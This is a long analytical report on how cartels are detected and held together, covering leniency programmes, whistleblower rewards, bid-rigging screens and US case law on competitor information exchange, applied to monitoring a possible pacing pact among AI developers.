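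*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) examined every criminal charge the Justice Department brought against cartels from 1985 to 2005. Discoveries jumped around the 1993 revision of the department's leniency program and then dropped below their earlier level, as one would expect if leniency both exposed existing cartels and deterred new ones. Miller's estimates imply that the rate of discovery rose by roughly 60% and that the rate at which cartels formed fell by about as much.

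This is a clever use of incomplete data, but it rests on one policy change in one country, and anything else that discouraged cartels in the later 1990s would produce the same pattern. Steffen Brenner studied the EU's first leniency programme, introduced in 1996, and found no clear sign that it had destabilised cartels. That programme left more to the European Commission's discretion, so a company could be less sure how much leniency it would get for confessing.

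Laboratory experiments let researchers count undetected cartels. Maria Bigoni and three colleagues (2012) had pairs of participants set prices repeatedly. The participants could choose to discuss prices first, at the risk of a fine. Fines without leniency led to fewer cartels but higher prices in those that formed, because participants reported partners who undercut them, even though they were fined too. Adding leniency deterred more cartels but made those that still formed more stable. When participants could earn a reward for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

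In a follow-up experiment, the same group found that with leniency, a high fine strongly deterred collusion even when the authority had no chance of detecting it unaided, because participants feared one another. Without leniency, the chance of detection mattered more, and when fines were low, participants used them as a cheap way to punish cheats.

Most earlier experiments treated any conversation between participants as illegal. In *The Leniency Rule Revisited*, Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2021) let participants talk freely and had another participant, acting as the authority, judge whether the talk amounted to a cartel. In this setup, leniency made no difference to how often cartels formed. The laboratory evidence for leniency is therefore good but not settled, and leniency's effect may depend on how clearly people know when they have broken the law.

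Authorities can also misuse leniency. Spagnolo and Marvão warn in *Cartels and Leniency* that an authority can win many convictions by being generous to applicants, but weaken deterrence in doing so. If most members of a cartel expect a large reduction in their fines, joining one costs less.

Of the 66 jurisdictions in an OECD database, 61 now have a leniency programme, but companies use these programmes less than they did a decade ago. In figures that exclude the United States, applications fell by 46% in 2020, when the pandemic also stopped most surprise inspections. They rose by 58% in 2023 to 383, the most since 2016 according to the OECD (2025), then fell by 20% in 2024. The yearly changes compound to a fall of more than a third between 2015 and 2024.

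Nobody knows how much of this decline reflects fewer cartels. Companies may fear the damages claims that follow a confession. Authorities may also have come to rely on applicants and cut back their own investigations, which would make it safer for cartel members to stay silent.

### Paying employees to report

In July 2025 the Justice Department began offering rewards to individuals who report antitrust crimes (Justice Department, 2025). It made the first payment on January 29, 2026, giving a whistleblower $1 million for information about EBLOCK, an online auction platform for used vehicles. Employees at a company that EBLOCK had bought were sharing confidential bids with another firm and agreeing on how much each would offer. EBLOCK agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*.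 Rewards range from 15% to 30% of the money recovered, so this one was about the maximum.

A company deciding whether to confess now has to worry about its own staff as well as its rivals. Several features described in King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) add to the pressure:

- An employee can earn a reward after an investigation has begun by bringing evidence the government lacks, and several employees can share one.
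- The opportunity ends when an employee receives a personal subpoena, and probably also when the company obtains a leniency marker.
- An employee who first complains inside the company keeps that date if he or she goes to the government within 120 days.
- People who took part in the cartel may be able to obtain both a reward and protection from prosecution.

The article's author helped launch the programme as an official and now advises companies that face it, and both roles give reason to stress its importance. The prediction that rewards in the largest cases could reach hundreds of millions of dollars follows from the percentages, but has not yet been tested in such a case. By the department's account, the early response was strong. A senior official described a "frenzy" of people coming forward, as Vasant (2026) reported in *US DOJ witnessing 'frenzy' as people seek whistleblower reward,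 Assefi says*.

An employee who reports a cartel usually risks their career for a reward that may arrive years later. In October the Justice Department (2026) tried to shorten that wait in a separate programme for reporting fraud, which pays part of the reward up front for tips that lead to criminal charges.

### Traces in prices and bids

A screen can point to a cartel that no member has reported. The best-known example comes from the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers in the early 1990s quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994) examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found that for 70 of them dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth, such as 1/8 or 3/8. The gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices is the dealer's profit, and without odd eighths it could not be less than 25 cents. On other American exchanges, traders in similar stocks used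 every eighth.

Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994. Almost at once, dealers in several of the largest stocks began to quote odd eighths, and their margins fell by nearly half. But their earlier avoidance of odd eighths did not prove an agreement, since dealers might have rounded prices out of habit. Justice Department investigators listened to recorded telephone calls and heard traders pressure colleagues who broke the convention. In 1996 two dozen firms settled with the department without admitting wrongdoing, and investors later won about $1 billion in a civil settlement.

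Most screens look for less peculiar patterns. Rosa Abrantes-Metz and three colleagues (2006) studied companies that had rigged bids to sell frozen fish to the US military. After the conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled. Cartel prices tend to be steady because every change requires a new agreement, and members may mistake an unexpected price cut for cheating. The researchers then searched for clusters of petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, with unusually steady prices between 1996 and 2002, and found none. This is weak evidence that the stations weren't colluding, and it doesn't show that the screen would have caught a petrol cartel.

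In a public tender, a screen can compare the bids with one another. Suppose four road builders compete and bid 100, 104, 109 and 117. If they had rigged the tender, the chosen winner might bid 115 and the other three 121, 122 and 123. Two measures separate these cases:

- The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. It is 6.8% for the competitive bids and 3.0% for the rigged ones.
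- The *relative distance* is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids. It is 0.6 in the competitive tender and 6 in the rigged one, because the losers bunch together but stay safely above the winner.

The Swiss competition authority applied measures like these to road-building tenders in the canton of St. Gallen, where it had no prior information about collusion. David Imhof, Yavuz Karagök and Samuel Rutz (2018) reported that the screens flagged a small group of local firms that seemed to take turns winning. The authority opened an investigation in 2013, with the power to search offices and seize documents, and fined the firms in 2016 using evidence from that investigation.

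Huber and Imhof (2019) trained machine-learning programs on such measures, using Swiss tenders that the authority already knew to be rigged or competitive. The programs classified more than 80% of new tenders correctly. Even with that accuracy, most of the tenders a screen flags could be competitive. If 100 of 1,000 tenders are rigged and the screen correctly classifies 80% of each kind, it flags 80 rigged tenders and 180 competitive ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged tenders are rigged.

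Screening several tenders from the same group of firms is much more accurate than screening one. If investigators act only when a screen flags at least six of a group's ten tenders, they will still catch 97% of groups that always collude and will wrongly suspect fewer than 1% of honest groups. This assumes that the screen's errors are independent across tenders, which they may not be, because an innocent local condition, such as a shared asphalt supplier, can make all ten look rigged.

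Later researchers have extended the method to electricity markets, to cartels that include only some of the bidders, and to executives' public statements. In a 2022 study by Huber, Imhof and Rieko Ishii, models trained and tested on Japanese tenders classified about nine in ten correctly. Accuracy fell substantially when models were trained on Swiss tenders and tested on Japanese ones, or the reverse, because some honest Japanese tenders resembled rigged Swiss ones, although Idowu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a model trained in one country can work in another. A cartel that knows how the screen works can also spread out its losing bids to avoid detection.

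### How many cartels escape

Nobody has a list of undiscovered cartels, so estimates of how many escape detection depend heavily on assumptions. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard (1991) estimated from the lifespans of American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 1988 that the chance of discovery was at most 13–17% a year. Emmanuel Combe and colleagues (2008) estimated about 13% for Europe, and Marc Ivaldi and colleagues (2015) about 24% for more than 200 cartels in developing countries.

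These calculations assume that cartels form and end at steady rates, and that recorded cartels resemble unrecorded ones. Even if both assumptions hold, cartel lifespans alone are not enough to work out how many cartels the authorities miss. Suppose the authorities discover a share d of cartels each year and another share c collapse unnoticed.

1. A cartel ends in one of the two ways at a combined rate of about c + d.
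2. Discovered cartels therefore last about 1/(c + d) years on average, and so do those that collapse.
3. The share that the authority ever discovers is **d/(c + d)**.

If discovered cartels last seven years on average, about 14% of cartels end each year, either because the authority detects them or because they collapse on their own. The authority might be catching every cartel (14% detected each year, none collapsing) or only one in seven (2% detected, 12% collapsing), and discovered cartels would have the same average lifespan in both cases. Bryant and Eckard's figure for the annual chance of detection is therefore a maximum.

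Peter Ormosi (2014) borrowed a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. If they mark 100 fish and 20 of those turn up in the next catch, that catch probably took about a fifth of the population. By treating repeated convictions of the same firms as recaptures, Ormosi estimated that the European Commission discovers fewer than a fifth of colluding firms. The method avoids the problem with estimates based on cartel lifespans, but a conviction may make a firm more careful or lead the authority to watch it more closely, and either could skew the result.

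Low detection rates require high penalties. The American Antitrust Institute's *American Cartel Enforcement in Our Global Era* (2017) cites the standard rule that a penalty should equal the harm to others divided by the chance of detection and proof. If a cartel causes $50 million of harm and that chance is 20%, the fine should be $250 million.

### Leniency and screens for an AI pact

The rate at which authorities discover cartels would be too low for an AI pact. A 13% chance of discovery per year is about 1.2% per month. Deterring four patient firms from cheating in the repeated game took a chance of about 3% per month, and far more if cheating brought a lasting lead. A pact would need inspectors with access, and leniency and screens could help them decide where to look.

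Leniency would work best against breaches that several companies hide together. Two developers might agree to ignore a limit, or a cloud company might run undeclared training for a customer, and each would fear that the other would report first. A developer that cheats alone has no partner who could report it, so the threat comes from its own staff. If 50 people know about a secret training run, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

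Whistleblower rewards would have to be large. An engineer who holds $10 million in company shares and expects a scandal to cut their value by a tenth would lose $1 million by reporting, as much as the EBLOCK whistleblower received. Legal protection from retaliation would not make up for that loss.

A developer that has cheated alone will confess if the reduced penalty is smaller than the penalty it expects by staying silent. If the fine is $1 billion and the chance of being caught is 20%, it should be willing to pay anything under $200 million to settle. A reduced penalty just below that level encourages confession without much reducing the expected penalty for cheating. Full immunity would be a mistake, because a developer could break the limit, finish its model and then confess without penalty. A price fixer that receives leniency still has to compensate its customers, and a developer should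 likewise have to give up its lead, for example by withholding the new model until its rivals have caught up.

Immunity and whistleblower rewards work only if a breach carries a penalty that companies want to avoid. The White House Accord imposes no fine for a breach, so immunity under it would give a company no benefit, and an employee promised a percentage of the fine would receive nothing. Governments would have to introduce a penalty before they could use either method.

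Screens could use the data that the pact requires developers to disclose. For example, if the rules become stricter above a certain test score, a cluster of models just below that score would be as suspicious as the missing odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq. Electricity use that stays high while a developer reports idle chips would also justify an inspection. Data centres produce hourly readings, so even a pact with five members would have plenty of measurements.

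A screen for breaches of a new AI pact would have almost no confirmed breaches to learn from. Huber and Imhof could train their programs on tenders that investigators had already classified as rigged or competitive, while the pact's verifiers would have to guess what cheating looks like and could not measure how often they were wrong. Developers would also supply much of the data and would know what the verifiers were looking for. The screen's results could therefore justify an unannounced inspection, but not a fine.

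## Which industry conditions made monitoring workable

Cartels with similar monitoring have had very different results. The lysine producers' sales reports helped keep their quotas in place for years, while the American railroads of the 1880s, which also collected figures on one another's traffic, repeatedly fell into price wars. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies of more than a thousand cartels to find out which ones last. They concluded that cheating only occasionally broke up a cartel. New competitors did more damage, as did members' failure to agree on how to adapt to changing conditions.

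### How long cartels last and what ends them

Across the samples Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, average cartel duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years, but individual cartels varied widely. Of 42 international cartels that authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, and about twice as many lasted four to six. Levenstein and Suslow also examined 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries with detailed histories, and the median episode lasted six years. The railroads' Joint Executive Committee was the least stable cartel in those industries, averaging less than two years of cooperation at a time. Economists have tested their theories of price wars most often on this unusually fragile cartel.

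The share of cartel breakdowns attributed to cheating depends on how researchers classify them. In four broad samples of international cartels, cheating and disagreement among members together ended between 24% and 59% of cartels, while new competitors and substitute products ended between 16% and 41%. In the 19 industries, new competitors ended just over a third of the 50 episodes, failed bargaining ended about a quarter, and cheating ended only three. Failed bargaining and cheating together ended about three in ten of these episodes, which is within the range from the broad samples. The evidence that cheating is a minor cause therefore comes from the detailed histories, where researchers could often distinguish a dispute over quotas from secret discounting. Even in those histories, the two can be hard to separate, because a member that thinks its quota is unfair has a motive to exceed it.

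Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that the United States or the European Union had convicted since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average, and almost four fifths ended when an antitrust authority intervened. Only six ended mainly because of cheating. In many of the others, members cheated occasionally without ending the cartel.

When the authorities intervene against a cartel, the underlying cause can be economic. The French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed to a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, but said nothing about another in methylglucamine, a chemical. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, had refused to join. The two members of the methylglucamine cartel, by contrast, controlled the whole world market.

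Levenstein and Suslow estimated how different features of a cartel changed its risk of ending in a given year. They separated cartels that authorities broke up on their own initiative from those that members abandoned, including by confessing. A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how members would compensate one another for sales above or below quota, and these were much less likely to fall apart. One-fifth of the cartels retaliated against cheating, and those were more likely to fall apart.

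The data show whether a cartel ever used a method, but not when. A cartel that lasted 15 years had more time to set up a compensation scheme than one that lasted two, so such schemes may look more protective than they are. The same bias should make retaliation look protective, yet cartels that retaliated broke down sooner. That makes the retaliation result harder to dismiss, but it does not prove that retaliation caused the breakdowns, because members often retaliated when they were already quarrelling over the terms.

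### The cartels missing from the record

Most of this evidence comes from cartels that were caught or left good records, which probably makes cartels look more durable than they are. Suppose half of all cartels last one year and half last ten, and authorities find 15% of active cartels each year. They will find 15% of the short-lived cartels but 80% of the long-lived ones, so long-lived cartels will make up about 84% of the sample instead of half.

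The same bias affects the evidence on why cartels broke down. A cartel that could not detect cheating may have collapsed within months, before it left any evidence for prosecutors or historians to find. Cheating could therefore be a rare cause of breakdown among recorded cartels because the cartels most vulnerable to it are missing from the record.

The record also omits industries that never tried to form a cartel. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores most, but short people rarely become professionals. Similarly, a condition that makes no difference among recorded cartels may still have determined which industries could form one. This matters for AI because developers are still deciding whether to enter an agreement.

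### Sixteen vitamin cartels with the same monitoring

*Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2022) offers a better comparison. In the early 1990s the Swiss company Roche organised cartels with 20 other producers, covering 16 vitamins and related products. Six of the cartels collapsed in 1994 or 1995, and the other ten ran smoothly until prosecution became imminent in 1999.

Monitoring does not seem to explain the difference. Every quarter, managers compared the members' reported sales with government import and export statistics. Each company made a given vitamin at only one or two plants, usually in its home country, so export figures were a good check on its reported sales.

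Inspections could not protect the vitamin C cartel from new competitors. Researchers at a Chinese government laboratory had invented a cheaper way to make vitamin C on a small scale, and the government later encouraged producers to use it. More than 20 Chinese firms had entered the market by 1995. Demand weakened at about the same time. The cartel might have survived either the new competition or the weaker demand alone, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Collusion Course*.

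Igami and Sugaya estimated whether cartel members gained more by keeping the agreement than by cheating. For vitamin C, cheating probably became more profitable around the time the cartel collapsed. For vitamins A and E and beta carotene, keeping the agreement remained more profitable until the prosecutions. They assumed that firms valued next year's profit at about 80% of this year's. In the simple repeated game with quarterly checks, such a firm would cheat only if the extra profit from one quarter of cheating were more than about 17 times what it would lose in each later quarter. Detection was fast enough to protect almost any cartel whose members still had much to lose, but the Chinese producers reduced what the vitamin C cartel's members had to lose.

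Only one of the four modelled cartels collapsed, so this is a limited test of the theory. But that case shows that an agreement can collapse despite good monitoring if its members no longer value it.

### The conditions one by one

The number of members is a poor predictor of how long a cartel lasts, even though small groups ought to be easier to police. The 81 convicted cartels had between two and 35 members, and larger ones were no more likely to break down. In an older American study, 64% of cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52% of smaller ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The share of the market that members control is a better predictor, and three studies linked a larger share with a longer life.

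Large groups usually relied on a trade association, as the sugar refiners did. Among the 81 cartels, those whose associations helped run the agreement were less likely to fall apart but more likely to be caught, because associations leave written records. A lawful agreement among AI developers could gain that stability without the risk.

Similar costs and sizes help cartel members agree. An agreement has to suit every member, so the one that gains least from it limits what the group can agree to. In two of the broad samples, cartels appear to have raised prices most when their members were few and alike. Igami and Sugaya simulated a merger between two vitamin C producers, BASF and Takeda. In their simulation, the merger strengthened the cartel if it cut the merged company's costs by 5%, but savings of more than 25% weakened the cartel by widening the cost gap with high-cost members.

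Cartels were also much more likely to break down if one member earned too little to pay the interest on its debts, whereas changes in general interest rates made no difference. Verifiers of an AI agreement would therefore have reason to monitor developers' finances as well as their chips.

The American electrical equipment cartel of the 1950s shows why standard products and frequent, small sales make monitoring easier. Its roughly 40 manufacturers sold switchgear in many small orders, so they could take turns winning them, rotating every two weeks. But a single order for a turbine generator could provide a year's sales, so no simple rotation would work and the companies had to keep talking to one another. In theory, though, standard products also make cheating more profitable, because customers will switch for a small discount.

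The evidence on Stigler's prediction that large buyers would undermine cartels is mixed. American export cartels that sold to a few large importing countries tended to dissolve sooner. But the citric acid cartel sold to Coca-Cola and Procter & Gamble, and concentrated buyers made no clear difference among the 81 convicted cartels. Some large buyers gained from a cartel that charged their smaller rivals more. In the Netherlands, big road builders colluded with suppliers of bitumen, which binds asphalt, to limit smaller builders' rebates.

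Cartels tend to break up sooner when demand grows fast or changes unexpectedly, while members can plan for a predictable cycle. A study of British industries, cited in Levenstein and Suslow's survey, found collusion most common where demand grew moderately. Rapid growth promises larger future profits, which should encourage restraint, but it also attracts new firms and makes it harder to agree on a fair division. The study of 81 cartels found no effect from economic cycles, perhaps because nothing after 1990 was comparable to the Great Depression or the Second World War.

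Visible prices and output must help in principle, but their effect is hard to measure because nearly every successful cartel found a way to observe its members. In four fifths of the 81 cartels, members exchanged information to monitor one another, which leaves few others for comparison. The strongest method was a joint sales agency, which sold all the members' output, so they had no prices of their own to cut in secret. Seven of the 19 closely studied industries used one, and most of those had relatively successful cartels.

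Barriers to entry are the condition with the most consistent support. Chinese producers' share of the world vitamin B6 market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the vitamin B6 cartel gave up. More than a third of the 81 cartels tried to keep competitors out, for instance by buying them or refusing to license technology. These tactics seem to have helped somewhat, but they could backfire. A cartel of insulated heating pipe makers harassed a competitor, Powerpipe, until it complained to the European Commission, which then uncovered the cartel.

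Slow technical change helps partly because it keeps barriers to entry in place. New technology determined the outcome for four of 54 cartels in one sample, but this undercounts cases like vitamin C, where a new process brought in new competitors. British industries that spent heavily on research and advertising also formed cartels less often.

### The AI industry on the same list

The AI industry does well on only some of these conditions:

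| Condition | AI industry in late 2026 | Effect on monitoring | Can a pact change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Five developers signed the White House Accord | Helps | Only by deciding whom to admit |
| Similar positions and strategies | Meta rejects the coordinated pacing that Anthropic proposed | Hinders | Partly, through its terms |
| Comparable products | Models differ in size, purpose and strengths | Hinders | Yes, with agreed tests |
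| Steady demand | Traffic on OpenRouter has doubled about every ten weeks since early 2024 | Hinders | No |
| Frequent, small transactions | Constant sales, but few large training runs | Mixed | Hardly |
| Visible output | Public releases and very large data centres, but hidden internal models | Mixed | Yes, with inside access |
| Barriers to entry | Frontier training is expensive, but outsiders are close behind | Mixed | Only with governments' help |
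| An organisation that collects information | Regular meetings under the accord, but no shared auditor | Hinders for now | Yes |
| Slow technical change | A frontier model on OpenRouter loses half its revenue share in about 12 weeks | Hinders | Yes, if pacing works |

Five developers are few enough for one team of evaluators to know them all. Their data centres are the nearest equivalent of the vitamin plants, because they are few and too large to hide. But a data centre's power use is weaker evidence of its activity than a vitamin plant's exports were of its output, because the data centre draws power both when serving customers and when training a secret model.

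Public releases let rivals examine one another's products at least every few weeks, but reveal little about the work between releases. Large training runs resemble orders for turbine generators in that they are few and each matters a great deal, and failing to detect one could be enough to make the pact fail.

AI developers are also harder to compare than vitamin producers. Vitamin C output can be compared in tons, but one AI model may be better at biology and another at writing code. If an agreement relied on a single score, a developer could get far ahead in abilities the score didn't measure.

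### Meta's reluctance

Meta's strategy differs most obviously from those of other developers. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg wrote that every developer has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and can do so by itself. He said Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent for several months to make it safe, without first asking others to do the same (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He also argued that companies should devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. A limit on automated AI research might therefore hurt Meta less than a limit on releases would.

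Zuckerberg rejected an industrywide slowdown again ten days later, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). But he then signed the White House Accord, which an unnamed source said he had helped to shape. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced his involvement to a state dinner the week before. Meta may be willing to join an agreement on safety controls as long as it doesn't set a common pace of development.

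A developer's position in the race also affects which limits it will accept. In July Zuckerberg said that Meta's work on AI agents was going more slowly than he had hoped (Wheatley 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast*). A pact that froze the developers' relative positions would be least attractive to those that hoped to catch up. In the vitamin C cartel, Takeda similarly complained repeatedly that it was unreasonable to keep market shares at their 1990 level. The other members threatened to leave unless Takeda cut its sales, and Takeda gave in. Developers could hardly make that threat to Meta, because leaving a pact would mean racing.

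If Meta stayed out of a pacing agreement altogether, it could weaken the agreement as Monsanto weakened the methionine cartel. The members might keep to their limits for a while but see less and less reason to do so.

### Developers outside the pact

Chinese developers would be outside any purely American pact, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. By July, most of OpenRouter's traffic went to open-weight models or to companies other than the four leading US developers. That share makes them look closer to the frontier than they are, because people use cheap models heavily for simple tasks.

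Entry would also harm an AI pact differently. A newcomer hurts a price cartel as soon as it takes customers, whereas an outsider threatens an AI pact if it can build equally dangerous models or if members fear it will overtake them. Suppose outsiders are eight months behind and progress at the rate members did before the pact. If members halve their speed, the outsiders will catch up after 16 months, however well the members are monitored.

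Newcomers would also have to join eventually, and the existing members would have to agree on the terms. High barriers to entry would make this easier, but deliberately raising them would confirm critics' suspicion that the pact exists to protect incumbents.

### What an agreement can change

Developers can choose common tests, admit evaluators and create an organisation that receives their reports, which would improve the conditions that depend on information. Developers cannot decide how many companies can build frontier models, how fast demand grows or what China does. Governments could affect some of this, for example by controlling chip exports or negotiating with China.

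A pacing agreement is meant to slow technical change, whereas a price cartel has to accept the pace of change in its industry. If the agreement worked, members would have longer to investigate a suspicious result and fewer surprises to explain. Its hardest period would therefore be the beginning, when models were still improving at full speed and the evaluators had little experience.

Cartels often needed years to learn how to monitor themselves. Swedish brewers negotiated for about a decade with little success before forming a cartel with better controls in 1894, and they didn't form the cartel that lasted 50 years until 1906. In the citric acid cartel, senior executives nicknamed "the masters" set the broad terms, while "the sherpas" compared sales every month. AI developers could copy that division of work at once, but a decade of failed attempts like the brewers' would be too long for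 them.

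## How antitrust law treats exchanges of information between competitors

An organisation that collected reports from AI developers and told each of them about the others would be running an *information exchange*, the passing of business data between competitors, directly or through a third party. Antitrust law allows many such exchanges, but judges and regulators are most suspicious of detailed, up-to-date ones, which are the best at exposing participants who break an agreement.

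### Evidence of a cartel, or a violation by itself

Suppose the two quarries email each other their invoices every Friday. If they have also agreed on a price, the emails help prove the agreement. American judges condemn price fixing under the *per se rule*, without examining its effects or the reasons for it, so a prosecutor only has to show that the quarries agreed.

The quarries' agreement to exchange invoices can violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, even if they never agreed on a price. In that case, a court applies the *rule of reason*, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. Exchanges usually come up in court as evidence of another agreement, and US agencies have rarely challenged an exchange by itself, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation*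 (2026).

Buyers of turkey who sued several meat processors made two claims. They claimed that the processors had agreed to cut production, using the processors' shared reports as evidence, and that the sharing was itself illegal. The judge let the first claim go ahead against three processors but ruled partly in those processors' favour on the second.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on the meat industry explains how an exchange of information can do harm without a cartel. A company that expects its rivals to see and match a price cut within days has little reason to make one. An exchange can also discourage innovation if it lets rivals quickly copy the most efficient company's methods. If a cartel exists or forms later, its members can use the same data to find and punish cheats.

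### Six American cases

The Supreme Court first condemned an exchange of information between competitors in *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921). Hardwood producers reported every sale to their trade association daily, including the price and the buyer's name, and the association sent the details to all of them each week. The association could audit the reports, and it sent no information to producers that failed to report. Members also estimated their future production, and the association's statistician repeatedly warned them against overproduction. The majority inferred that the members had agreed to restrict output and raise prices. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting, thought that small, scattered producers needed such figures to compete intelligently.

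Four years later, the makers of maple flooring won *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925). Their association circulated average costs, a book of freight rates, and figures on stocks and past sales. By the time of the lawsuit, it no longer revealed which member had supplied which figure, and it published much of the material in trade journals. The court found no proof that members had used the figures to agree on prices or output.

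In *Sugar Institute v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court accepted that refiners could announce their prices in advance, as they had done before the Institute existed. It objected that the refiners had agreed to stick to those prices and that the Institute withheld statistics in which buyers had a fair interest.

In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), a maker of cardboard boxes would ask a rival what it had last charged a particular customer, and the rival usually answered because it expected the same favour in return. The exchange involved no association and no promise to keep to a price. New producers were entering the market and prices were falling, but the court inferred that the exchange had kept prices from falling further, because a seller that knew its rival's price usually matched it. The dissenters saw no good evidence of this effect.

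In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), makers of plasterboard had telephoned one another to check the discounts that buyers claimed to have been offered elsewhere. Stigler had warned that buyers invent such offers. The companies said they called to comply with the law on price discrimination, which allowed a seller to favour one customer only to match a rival's genuine offer. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, since a seller could act on an honest belief that the offer was real without calling its rival. But it upheld the reversal of the companies' criminal convictions, because the trial judge had told the jury to presume intent from the effect on prices. It also said that exchanges of price data are not illegal per se, and that their legality depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

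*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) applied this approach to wages. Oil companies had shared current salaries and planned salary budgets through consultants, who combined the figures, sometimes from only three companies. Employees could not see the results. A federal appeals court reinstated an employee's lawsuit but did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

| Case | Age of the data | Did it identify companies? | Could customers or workers see it? | Market | Result |
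|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Column | Days old, plus forecasts | Yes | No, according to the majority | 365 producers with a third of output | Unlawful |
| Maple Flooring | Past sales | Not after 1923 | Much of it | 22 producers with about 70% of output | Lawful |
| Sugar Institute | Current, plus the next day's prices | Prices did, most other figures did not | In part | 14 of 15 cane sugar refiners | Partly unlawful |
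| Container | Latest price | Yes | No | 18 producers with about 90% of regional sales | Unlawful |
| Gypsum | Current offers | Yes | No | Eight producers with 94% of sales | Convictions overturned |
| Todd | Current salaries and future budgets | Groups as small as three | No | 14 employers with 80–90% of the workforce | Lawsuit went ahead |

No single factor in the table explains the results. The flooring makers had a more concentrated market than the hardwood producers but still won their case, because they shared past figures without company names and let outsiders see them. The hardwood case also shows that a court may condemn an exchange even in a market with hundreds of sellers if someone uses the figures to urge restraint. Anyone who circulated AI developers' training figures with a reminder to go slowly would be doing something similar.

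### The safety zone and its withdrawal

For years companies had a more precise guide than the cases. In 1996 the Justice Department and the FTC said that they would not normally challenge an exchange of price and cost data between health-care providers that met three conditions:

1. A third party, such as a trade association, consultant or government agency, managed the survey.
2. The participants' data were more than three months old.
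3. Each published statistic used data from at least five providers, none of which supplied more than 25% of it by weight, and nobody could work out any one provider's prices or pay.

Companies in other industries treated this *safety zone* as a rule of thumb. Five AI developers would be just enough to meet the third condition for a figure on their combined computing power, but only if all five reported and none had more than a quarter of the total. If the largest had 30%, the figure would fall outside the zone.

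The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Doha Mekki, a senior antitrust official, argued that modern algorithms could learn a competitor's strategy even from old or combined data. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had treated current data, future plans and individual companies' figures as riskier than old or combined data. The withdrawals did not change the statute or the court decisions, but companies no longer had the agencies' assurance that certain exchanges would go unchallenged.

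FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the previous administration had dropped the 2000 guidelines "entirely out of spite and resentment", according to the FTC. On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing them and asked about data sharing, among other topics, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). They later extended the comment deadline to May 21, Pillsbury reported.

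The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and appear to have published no replacement by early December. In November, most of the antitrust experts in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still saw value in guidance for AI developers. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement.

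### Agri Stats and RealPage

Two recent settlements are the best indication of what US enforcers will accept. Agri Stats, an Indiana company, took data directly from meat processors' accounting systems and gave them detailed comparisons of their prices, costs and output. Its customers sold more than 90% of American broiler chickens and turkeys and 80% of pork, according to Economic Liberties, a campaign group that criticised the government for settling. The government sued in 2023. In February 2026 a judge refused to rule for Agri Stats without a trial because too many facts were in dispute, according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). The parties settled in May, shortly before the trial.

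The complaint reproduced in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) describes an information exchange that would have been useful to most of the cartels discussed in earlier sections. Agri Stats audited the data, so processors couldn't hide their figures from one another. The complaint says these audits reduced distrust and "cheating" on agreements. Like the hardwood association a century earlier, Agri Stats gave reports only to companies that supplied their own figures. When the pork producer Seaboard temporarily dropped out, an executive at a rival asked when it would be back.

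According to the complaint, the chief executive of Sanderson Farms, a chicken producer, told investors in 2009 that it made no sense to increase production because Agri Stats' data showed that "nobody's going to ramp up". The government cited the remark as evidence of harm to competition. An AI developer that received the same reassurance about its rivals' training runs might also hold back, which supporters of pacing AI development would consider a success.

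The Justice Department relied on the economist Marc Rysman's work to show that the reports had raised prices. Processors were nearly twice as likely to raise the price of a product that Agri Stats marked as cheap as to lower the price of one it marked as expensive. Allowing for other influences, Rysman found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% after the processors stopped taking part. Bacon prices rose by over 20% when Agri Stats began reporting on bacon and fell by 8.6% when it stopped.

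The changes in both directions make coincidence less likely, but Rysman was the government's expert and no court tested the figures at trial. According to WilmerHale, Agri Stats argued that there was no empirical evidence of market-wide price increases or output cuts.

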